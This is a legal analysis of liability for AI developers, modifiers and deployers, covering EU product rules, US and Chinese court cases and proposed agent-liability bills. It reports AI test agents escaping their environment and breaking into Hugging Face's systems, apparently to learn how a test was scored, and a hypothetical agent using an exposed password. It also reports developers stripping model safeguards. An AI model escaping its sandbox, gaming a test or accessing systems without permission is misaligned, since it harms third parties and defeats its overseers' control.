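The Directive covers products that first reach the EU market, or first enter commercial use there, after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", so neither the old directive nor the new one covered products released that day. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. If A published its weights in summer 2026 and B releases its version in January 2027, the new rules apply to B's product but probably not to A's component.

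Member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt national laws. Reed Smith found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest ahead. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, so at least four states finished before the deadline.

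Other countries were still far behind in the final week before the deadline. Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, although the responsible department had indicated that it would meet the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported the same day that Austria had held a consultation but had no government bill in parliament. France, where E lives, had not published a draft when Reed Smith did its survey.

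If France is late in transposing the Directive, E cannot rely on it directly against a private company such as B. French judges must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they may not be able to order disclosure or apply a presumption if French law provides no basis for it.

### The proposed AI Liability Directive

The European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove fault-based claims over harm from AI. It might have helped some people the product rules don't cover. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law, and the European Parliament was still arguing about the decision in October 2026.

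*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes that debate, in which Socialist and Green members called for new liability legislation. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Directive 2024/2853 already covers the AI equivalent of an exploding charger, while the AI Act mostly imposes duties towards regulators and does not give an injured person a general claim for compensation, so neither argument quite addresses the gap. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, another supporter of new rules, about the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies have contributed to a system.

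Italy has partly filled the gap with its own Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September. The decree lets courts order disclosure of system logs and presume that a breach of the AI Act caused the damage, but it does not create strict liability. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* adds that a claimant can demand details of the defendant's liability insurance within 30 days and sue the insurer directly.

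### Garcia v. Character Technologies

No federal statute in the United States classifies AI software as a product for strict liability claims, so judges have to apply state law. The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with role-playing characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

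On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Conway held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had objected to design choices such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. Conway also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

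This distinction would make E's claim harder in an American court, because a wrong dosage looks like content and American courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. E would have to argue that the design was defective, for example because B's chatbot had no separate check on answers about medication. But design and content are hard to separate in a language model, since training is part of the design and also determines the model's words.

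The claim against Google matters more to original developers. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating the component and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google engineers had first built the underlying model at Google, and that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud chips. Conway found these allegations sufficient. She also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted the company's wrongdoing to proceed. Google denied designing the app "or any component part of it", according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother over suicide* (2025).

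Conway rejected one version of the component theory, holding that Google had not supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to a model Google had made public. This gives Developer A limited help, because B's product contains A's actual weights. But A took no part in building B's product, so E would have to prove that the weights themselves were defective. Google was much closer to Character Technologies than A is to B. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that Google had licensed the company's technology and hired its key engineers.

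The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether Google had supplied part of it, so the case mainly shows that such claims can survive an early motion to dismiss.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court. Developers would be strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects. The harms covered would include financial and reputational injury, which the European Directive omits.

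A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. The bill defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated and that alters the system's purpose, function or design. Changes that only reduce risk do not count. A would not be strictly liable for harm "solely caused" by such a modification, but E could argue that A's fragile safeguards had contributed to the harm.

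Under the bill's harshest rule for deployers, even a clinic that had changed nothing can be liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is insolvent, is beyond the court's jurisdiction or cannot otherwise be made to answer for the harm. An American clinic that bought its chatbot from B, a company in Singapore, could have to pay for harm caused by B's defect if the court had no power over B. The clinic could seek reimbursement from B, but the patient had already been unable to sue that company. If B were before the court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss the clinic from the case at its request, unless the clinic had modified or misused the system.

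In June 2026 the bill was still with the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to the wtfvote.us tracker page *AI LEAD Act*. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

### The Hangzhou ruling

In June 2025 a user in China asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it invented a campus. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and invited him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG writes that the court dismissed the claim in January 2026 and that neither side appealed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) says the court published the case on 29 December 2025, so the date of the judgment is uncertain.

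One issue in a Chinese case over AI hallucinations was whether fault or strict product liability should apply, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*. The judges treated the chatbot as a service, so the user had to prove fault and actual harm. They found neither, and held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company. They also warned that strict liability could hinder innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*.

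Chinese courts are not formally bound by one another's ordinary judgments, although the news site Sixth Tone describes this ruling as a precedent. The user in this case had also lost very little, and a court might be less willing to require proof of fault from a patient injured by a medical chatbot. For now, a modifier that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has a good argument that it is liable only for carelessness, while the same product would be subject to strict liability in the EU.

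In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has proposed adopting the European approach. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027. The government will decide whether to legislate after the Law Commission's final report.

### Would small modifiers stop publishing?

The main argument for making B strictly liable is that B profits from the model and can spread the cost of injuries through insurance and prices, while E cannot. Suppose B's chatbot serves 100,000 patients a year, a defect seriously injures one in a million, and average damages are €500,000. The expected cost is €50,000 a year, or 50 cents per patient. B could add that to its price, and injured patients would not have to bear the loss alone. B would also have a reason to consider whether to release the product at all.

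The argument is weakest in assuming that B can get insurance. If the true rate of injury is one in 100,000, the cost rises to €5 per patient, and insurers have little experience with a newly modified model to help them tell the two rates apart. The Directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, and the European Commission does not have to report on its availability until 9 December 2030. One large claim may bankrupt an uninsured start-up, and E would then gain little from B's strict liability.

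The objection to strict liability is that small modifiers would stop publishing. The open-source exclusion largely answers this for hobbyists, as long as they act outside a commercial activity. Small software companies have some protection too, because a manufacturer that builds their software into its product can agree not to claim reimbursement from them. The Directive gives effect to that agreement if the software company was small enough when it released the software. But an injured person can still sue the software company directly for the whole sum.

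The objection is therefore strongest for a business such as a two-person consultancy that publishes a free medical model to attract clients. It earns almost nothing from the model, but a court could still find that it supplied the model commercially. If another company built the model into a product with thousands of users, the consultancy could owe millions for a use it never priced or insured. Such a business would have good reason to stop publishing. Nobody yet knows how many would, because the European rules are only now taking effect and the Hangzhou judges' warning was a prediction.

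The argument for strict liability is much stronger for B, which chose to sell medical advice, charges for it and can decide how many patients to serve. If B cannot get insurance at a price that clinics will pay, the product may be too dangerous to sell, or insurers may not understand it yet. Insurers' lack of understanding would be a reason for public support for insurance or a compensation fund, which the Directive allows member states to set up, but a poor reason to make E bear the loss.

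## Criminal liability of modifiers and deployers

Under strict liability, company B may have to compensate patient E even though it did nothing wrong. But to convict B of a crime, a prosecutor usually has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that B did something the law forbids, with the mental element the offence requires. If the offence consists of causing a result, such as an injury, the prosecutor must also prove that B caused it.

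American lawyers commonly distinguish four mental elements. Suppose B removes its model's refusals to discuss lethal doses, and someone dies:

| Mental element | What the prosecutor must prove | How it might apply to B |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The defendant wanted the result | B wanted users to poison people |
| Knowledge | The defendant was practically certain of the result | A customer had told B exactly what he was going to do |
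| Recklessness | The defendant knew of a serious, unjustified risk and went ahead | B's own tests showed the danger, and it sold the model to the public anyway |
| Negligence | The defendant should have known of the risk | B never tested the model |

Negligence is rarely enough for a serious crime, but French law punishes careless conduct that causes serious injury, and this could affect clinic D. An individual who contributed only indirectly, such as the clinic's director, is guilty only if he deliberately broke a specific safety rule or exposed patients to a particularly serious risk that he must have known about. Companies do not have this protection, so a French prosecutor could charge D itself over an ordinary lapse.

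Causation would be the weak point of that prosecution. In the hypothetical tests, there was a 67% probability that D's standing instructions caused the dangerous answer. That is enough for E's civil claim, but no criminal court should convict on that figure alone, because it leaves a one-in-three chance that the model would have given the same answer without those instructions.

The mental element is easiest to prove against people who adapt a model in order to break the law. It is harder to prove against those who supply a model that someone else misuses, and hardest when an AI agent commits what looks like an offence without anyone intending it.

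### The Alien Chat convictions

The developers of Alien Chat, a Chinese AI companion app, connected it to a foreign language model, bypassed the model's safeguards and launched the app in 2023. Police detained two men in April 2024, after users complained. By then the app had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan in membership fees, according to 扬子晚报's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026). Police took 12,495 chats from 150 randomly selected paying users and classified 3,618 of them, or 29%, as obscene. Of the 150 users, 141 had at least one such chat.

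In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted both men of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. El País' *China abre la vía judicial para castigar a los creadores* explains that Chinese authorities interpret pornography broadly, and that the judges treated the chat logs as electronic works that could be obscene. The judges also held that an AI system cannot be a subject of criminal law, so responsibility falls on the people who design, adjust and profit from it.

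The judges based the conviction largely on the defendants' control over the app. In their view, the defendants had built and optimised it to keep producing sexual content, and its output was highly controllable and predictable (經濟通 (2026), *【ＡＩ】內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判，開發者及營運者一審判囚4年及1年6個月*). The defendants had also advertised the sexual chats to attract paying users, which was evidence of their purpose (廖 (2026), *陸網友「與AI聊色」！開發者涉「製猥褻物品牟利罪」被判刑4年*).

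The defence argued that the lead developer had only wanted livelier, more human companions. It also argued that the chats arose from the interaction between user and model, so the developers had not produced them. On appeal, both men disputed that their changes had been decisive.

If 141 of 150 paying users received obscene text, as the police sample indicates, the developers could hardly have thought it was a rare accident. But the sample does not show how often the original model would have written the same things for the same users, which is needed to measure the effect of the defendants' changes. The appeal judges seem to have seen this difficulty. They adjourned the first hearing in January 2026 to obtain expert opinions on the technology, according to a defence lawyer quoted in The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026).

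### Production and dissemination

On 3 December 2026, the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court upheld both men's sentences but changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit (刘, 2026, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, Beijing News). The judgment is final.

Chinese officials disagreed about the charge from the beginning. The police detained the lead developer on suspicion of production. Prosecutors approved his arrest for production, dissemination and illegal use of an information network. The police then recommended charges of production and illegal use of a network, but prosecutors charged him only with dissemination. The trial court convicted him of production.

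The trial judges had found no dissemination because each chat was private, between one user and the model, and in their view nothing circulated in the usual sense. The appeal court must have disagreed, at least in part, but the first press reports do not give its reasons.

The court may have relied on the app's public features. Users could publish characters for others to talk to, and the operators ranked the popular ones and rewarded their creators. On that narrow reading, the operators disseminated obscene material by promoting the characters that produced it, and a private chat alone would still not count as dissemination. But the court may instead have decided that sending obscene text to a paying user is dissemination, even if nobody else sees it.

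The broader reading would matter greatly to deployers. As the trial court understood it, production depends on having shaped what the model writes, so it mainly applies to people who modify models or bypass their safeguards. Dissemination depends on supplying the material. Suppose a company bought access to someone else's altered model and offered it unchanged to customers, knowing what it wrote. The company would have a good defence to production but perhaps none to dissemination, because it could no longer rely on every conversation being private.

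### The Yuyao case and the defence that users caused it

A second Chinese court had meanwhile heard a case about AI-generated images. Zheng, a former AI programmer at a large Chinese games company, assembled a team in 2024 after coming across a foreign AI sex chatbot. The team bypassed the safeguards of an existing model and launched its service on an overseas platform in January 2025. Users chose characters to talk to and spent credits on pictures, paying about $24,000 in total. The service generated more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones, according to *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), an article in China's Legal Daily (法治日报).

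Investigators checked 12,500 of the still images and found that over 9,000 were obscene. They also checked all of the animated images and found that over 5,000 were obscene. The Yuyao People's Court, in Zhejiang province, fined Zheng and five others and sentenced them to terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. Global Times also reports that nobody appealed, so the judgment is final.

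The defendants argued that no picture existed until a user had selected a character and typed a request. The judges replied that users could act only within a technical framework the defendants had built, so the defendants had substantial control over the output and their conduct was a direct cause of it. Zhu Zhanglin, one of the court's judges, added that "technological neutrality" does not excuse developers who turn a general tool into one for breaking the law.

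This reasoning is convincing for Zheng's team, but it would cover too many deployers if control were the only test, because users of every chatbot act within a framework that somebody else built. Suppose a determined user gets D's medical chatbot to write something obscene. D chose the settings and could have blocked the answer, so it had some control, but it would be strange to call D a producer of obscene material. Zheng and the developers of Alien Chat differ from D because they deliberately removed a protection to sell what it had blocked. Their business was to fulfil such requests, so a user's request can hardly break the chain of causation.

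Another difficulty is how to count generated pictures. Under a 2004 interpretation by China's highest court and procuratorate, 200 obscene pictures are enough for the offence, and 5,000 make it especially serious, with a minimum of ten years in prison. Zheng's team exceeded 5,000 in the sample alone, but the Yuyao court treated the case as one of ordinary seriousness, which carries three to ten years. Zhu said that courts should discount numbers inflated by how easily the technology produces pictures. He also said they should distinguish pictures made on request from those generated in bulk, and private exchanges from public ones. This seems sensible, since a literal count would punish almost any commercial image service as severely as a large pornography ring.

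El País reports that some Chinese lawyers consider the Alien Chat conviction a delicate precedent for generative AI developers, while others welcome it for drawing a clear line. The two judgments leave many intermediate cases unresolved, such as that of a modifier who weakened a safeguard by accident, or who noticed illegal output only later and was slow to stop it.

### The British offence of adapting an image generator

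In Britain, making or possessing images of child sexual abuse was already a crime, whether or not AI produced them. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, adds an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a program or electronic file, such as an AI model, that was made or adapted to create such images. The maximum sentence is five years.

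The word "adapts" covers modifiers directly. Someone who fine-tuned an ordinary image model for this purpose would commit the offence as soon as they finished the model file, even if nobody used it. Prosecutors would not have to show who requested an image, or whether the user or the modifier caused it, so the Yuyao defendants' argument would be irrelevant. The offence does not cover a general image model that someone could misuse, because its developer did not make or adapt it for that purpose.

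Criminal liability is less clear when someone trains a model to produce adult pornography and it also produces illegal images of children. The modifier might say he never wanted the model to be able to produce those images. A court would probably look at his training data, how he described the model and what he did once he knew. Testing a model for this ability is also legally risky, because the test may produce an illegal image. In November 2025 the government proposed letting ministers authorise certain bodies to carry out such tests.

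It is unclear whether the offence was in force by December 2026, because ministers can bring an offence into effect long after Parliament passes it. A court cannot convict anyone for conduct before the offence took effect. But possession continues from day to day, so a person who made such a model years earlier and still has it when the offence takes effect could be guilty from then on.

### Helping someone else commit a crime

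A modifier or deployer may supply a model to somebody who uses it for fraud. Under the federal aiding and abetting statute in the United States, a helper faces the same punishment as the person who commits the crime. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the helper must do something to advance the offence and must intend it to succeed. Knowing the plan in advance and taking part anyway is usually enough to prove that intention.

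The most useful decision for suppliers of technology is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman acting for the Islamic State group killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on 1 January 2017. The American relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that lets victims of terrorism claim compensation from those who knowingly give it substantial assistance. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, but had done too little to remove it.

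The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies had provided the group with the same services as everyone else, and their algorithms matched its content to users as they did any other content. A company is liable only if it consciously and culpably participates in the wrong so as to help it succeed. Knowing that some users are terrorists and failing to stop them is not enough. The case was civil, but the Court based its test on the common law of aiding and abetting, both civil and criminal, so the test is a good guide to what a prosecutor would have to prove.

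If B has 10,000 customers and one uses its model to write false insurance claims, *Taamneh* should protect B. That would change if the customer had explained the fraud and paid B to fine-tune the model for it, because B would then have known about a particular crime and done special work to help. The Court left room for liability when a company provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells goods so dangerous that supplying them to a known terrorist group would count as helping.

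Most real cases are likely to fall between these two. Suppose B publishes a model with its safeguards removed and advertises it on a forum where people exchange stolen card numbers. B knows that many of the readers trade in stolen cards but knows nothing about any one of them. The choice of forum is evidence that B wanted criminals to use the model. The plaintiffs in *Taamneh* could not show a similar intent on Twitter's part. Prosecutors would still need to link the model to at least one actual crime. People who sell criminals access to AI services with the safeguards bypassed, as Microsoft accuses the Storm-2139 network of doing, have an even weaker defence than B.

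The Court applied the same approach to manufacturers in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico claimed that American gun makers had aided illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers they knew were dishonest. The Court unanimously found this insufficient, because the makers sold to all their dealers on similar terms and Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had helped. Developer A could rely on this decision if it published weights for everyone and knew only that some people would misuse them. Congress has given gun makers special protection that AI developers lack, but the Court's reasoning about aiding did not depend on it.

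Other laws set a lower standard for convicting helpers. In New York, a person commits the lesser offence of criminal facilitation by giving someone the means to commit a serious crime while believing that the recipient probably intends to commit one. In England, a person commits an offence by doing something capable of assisting a crime while believing that the crime will happen, even if it never does. In China, a person who knowingly provides technical support for online crime faces up to three years in prison if the circumstances are serious. B's forum advertisement might meet any of these standards more easily than the American federal one.

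### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a browser or a programming environment, and one model can run as many agents at once. OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" involving two of its models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to work out how the test was scored.

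The obvious law to apply is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Its central offences punish a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. One provision covers reckless damage, but the prosecutor must still prove that the access was intentional. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

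In the Hugging Face breach, it is hard to find anyone who had that intention:

- The employees who started the test wanted the agents to solve its tasks. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not identify them as the likely attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.
- OpenAI, the company, can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for its benefit. But if no employee had the necessary intention, the company has none either.
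- The agents chose the target and the method, but they are not legal persons, and no court can convict them.

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would make them read like a criminal indictment with a confession. The replacement matters because an employee's intention counts as the company's, whereas a program has no intention in the legal sense that could count that way. Ohm also said that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

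Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. This helps someone who sues for damages, because the company cannot blame the software as if it were an independent contractor. It helps a prosecutor much less. A person who uses a tool to break into a computer is guilty because he meant to break in, and calling the agent a tool does not prove that anyone had that intent.

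Leonard Bailey, who formerly led cybersecurity work in the Justice Department's computer crime unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for a charge over these hacks. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, is more optimistic about a charge. He argues that the first company whose agents did this could claim ignorance, but that after several incidents, another would be at least "knowing".

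Kajunju's argument is stronger for the autumn of 2026 than for July. By then OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations about its agents' activity, and the public knew about attempts to enter government websites. But knowing that agents sometimes break into computers, without knowing that these agents are breaking into this one, is only awareness of a risk. Lawyers usually call that recklessness, and the central CFAA offences require more. A prosecutor could try to rely on wilful blindness, a doctrine that treats a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. The doctrine would be hard to apply to a company that monitored its agents and published the results, but much easier if the company had switched off the logs.

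### What a deployer's knowledge changes

OpenAI both developed the models and ran the agents, but most deployers will run an agent that somebody else trained. Suppose clinic D opens an American branch and gives an agent a browser and access to the clinic's email account so that it can collect patients' test results. A laboratory's website is slow, so the agent finds a password that someone has left exposed and uses it to enter the laboratory's server. D has not committed the main CFAA offence, because nobody there knew about the intrusion or wanted it.

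The laboratory then writes to D, describes the intrusion and asks D to stop. If D's manager reads the letter and leaves the agent running with the same task and access, the next intrusion differs from the first because she now knows what the agent does, on which server, and that the laboratory has not permitted it. She might still say that she hoped it would not happen again, but a jury would not have to believe her. The safest course for D is to stop the agent as soon as D receives a credible complaint, and to keep the records.

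B's criminal liability would depend on what it changed. If B fine-tuned the agent to complete more tasks and the agent became more willing to use exposed passwords, B caused part of the problem unintentionally. If B trained the agent to ignore access restrictions because customers found them annoying, it is closer to the modifiers in the Chinese cases. It deliberately made unauthorised access more likely, even if it had no particular computer in mind.

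The person whose computer an agent entered can also sue. The CFAA allows a civil claim if the loss is at least $5,000, but Dickinson Wright notes that the claim generally requires the same proof of intent. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer access and unfair competition laws. Negligence may be a better basis, since the plaintiff does not have to show that anyone intended to hack the computer.

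### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Their bill would leave the ordinary hacking offences in place and add separate tests for those who run agents and those who build them. MeriTalk, a news service on government technology, describes both:

| | Present CFAA | Proposed test for operators | Proposed test for developers |
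|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who accesses a computer | Anyone who runs an AI agent | Anyone who develops an AI agent |
| What they must know or intend | That they are accessing the computer, and the facts that make this unauthorised | That they are running the agent | They knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |
| What else the prosecutor must prove | Depends on the offence, for example that the defendant obtained information | The agent recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking | They did not put reasonable safeguards in place |

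The important change for operators is that the test would require them to have knowingly run the agent, rather than to have intentionally accessed the computer. D's manager could then be guilty of an offence for the first intrusion, before any letter arrived, if the rest of the test was met. But it is unclear what it means for an agent to cause damage "recklessly", since recklessness is a human state of mind. The natural interpretation is that the operator must have been reckless in how it deployed the agent, and Hawley has described the idea in those terms, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. If Congress means this, it should say so in the text, because otherwise courts may have to decide whether software consciously ignored a risk.

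The developers' test is stricter in one respect, because "had reason to know" is close to negligence. A developer could therefore be criminally liable for a danger it had failed to notice. This part of the test may not matter much for capable agents, because after the incidents of 2026 any company selling them would find it hard to claim it had no reason to know that they can hack. Liability would then depend almost entirely on whether the company's safeguards were reasonable.

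Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate hearing that agents work too fast, and in too great a volume, for humans to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Whether one model is a reasonable monitor for another is unsettled, and a jury might have to decide without any established industry practice for comparison.

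The test is also hard to apply to a chain of developers. Suppose A publishes an agent with good safeguards, and B removes them and sells the result. A can argue that its safeguards were reasonable when it released the agent. But if A knew that anyone could easily remove them, a prosecutor might reply that they were not reasonable for an open-weight model. B is the more natural defendant if the bill's definition of a developer includes someone who only modifies an agent. Otherwise, B might be liable only for agents it runs itself.

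Murphy says the bill would force the heads of large AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time", and Hawley has promised higher criminal penalties. Under the current CFAA, recklessly causing damage through intentional unauthorised access carries up to five years in prison for a first offence if the loss is at least $5,000 or the harm is otherwise serious. The bill would also make developers liable for damages. Federal and state attorneys general could ask courts, before any conviction, to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

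A company could not use a contract to transfer its criminal liability to someone else. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term may determine who pays for a civil claim, but neither it nor an indemnity can bind a prosecutor or transfer a prison sentence.

Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help, even if Congress wanted to cover these hacks, because laws of this kind are supposed to be technology-neutral. His concern has some force, since an offence written for AI agents would punish a company for a hack by an agent but not for the same damage caused by a badly written conventional program. However, a conventional program does not usually choose its own targets, which may justify a special rule for agents.

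Ohm accepts a role for criminal law but recommends that Congress adopt strict liability for AI developers. The two are compatible. Strict civil liability seems more useful for an event like the Hugging Face breach, because it would apply even if OpenAI's safeguards had been reasonable. Criminal punishment fits better when a company ignored clear warnings.

The political opposition is broader. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and Republicans on Hawley's own subcommittee, including Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, stressed the need to stay ahead of China. Some members of the House prefer emergency powers to liability. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to act against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm.

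*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the Hawley-Murphy bill as it was introduced. The bill had not become law by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright published its analysis. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

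## Contractors, model hosts and resellers

Suppose clinic D hired an outside consultant to write its chatbot's standing instructions, and the consultant's careless wording injured patient E. E can sue the consultant, who may have little money to pay damages. Whether D is also liable for the consultant's mistake depends on the relationship between them. The same question arises when a company pays someone else to test a model, host it or sell access to it.

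### When one party is liable for another's mistakes

If an employee of D had written the instructions carelessly, D would be liable even if its managers had done nothing wrong. A company is generally not liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor, which runs its own business and decides how to do the work. Courts look at the actual working arrangement, so a "consultant" who works in D's office all year under D's manager may count as an employee.

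D can still be liable for its own carelessness towards E, for instance if it chose an obviously unqualified consultant or ignored complaints about the wording. Some duties also cannot be delegated, so a company that hands over the work remains liable if the contractor does it badly. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a severe brain injury in a swimming lesson that her school had left to a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority would be liable if the contractor's staff had been careless. It reasoned that the school had taken charge of a vulnerable person, and said that patients are owed the same kind of duty.

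In an English court, E could argue that advising her was part of D's treatment and that D remained responsible for it no matter who did the work. D would reply that the consultant and company B only supplied equipment, as the maker of a thermometer does. This reply is weaker if the chatbot replaced an appointment.

An agent acts on behalf of another party, the principal, and normally under its control. The principal is liable for what the agent does within the authority the agent was given or appeared to have. The agent remains liable for its own wrongs. Some statutes also impose the principal's duties on the agent, which can make a software supplier liable under a law meant to regulate its customers.

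### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known attempt to use such a statute against an AI supplier is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who suffers from anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software. All of them rejected him, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in February 2023 but did not sue the employers.

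The federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the original complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. In her main ruling on the amended complaint, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Lin held that a supplier is an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants.

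Lin gave the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's software allegedly did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin reasoned that it made no difference whether a program or a person did this, because otherwise an outside recruiter could avoid the discrimination laws by selling an automated version of the same work.

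Lin also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor, without its customers' knowledge, designs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this. It seemed to Lin that nobody would be liable if agents could not be.

Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because he had found the jobs himself and Workday only screened him. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect is different from intending it. She allowed his disparate impact claims to continue, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group whatever the motive.

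The case has grown considerably since then:

| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lin provisionally allows a collective action for age discrimination, so that other applicants can join |
| July 2025 | She includes applicants assessed by HiredScore, a tool Workday acquired later |
| June 2026 | She lets most of the claims under California's discrimination law proceed |
| September 2026 | The applicants ask her to certify a class action covering race, sex, age and disability |
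| November 2026 | Workday opposes the class action and asks her to dissolve the age collective |
| March 2027 | Scheduled hearing on the class action |

Workday argued that it could not be liable as an agent under Californian law unless its customers were liable too. Lin rejected this argument in the June ruling (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Under a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity. Because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in California, the state's law can also protect applicants who live elsewhere.

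The dispute is now mainly about whether one trial can settle the question for everyone. More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective, and the proposed class could include millions. The applicants argue that Workday used the same screening design across its customers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday replies that each customer configures the software differently and makes its own decisions, and that nobody has shown that its tools assessed most of the applications (Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026)). It also claims that most customers never used one of the three disputed functions, which compares the skills on a CV with those in the job advertisement, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. Lin had not decided either request by 12 November.

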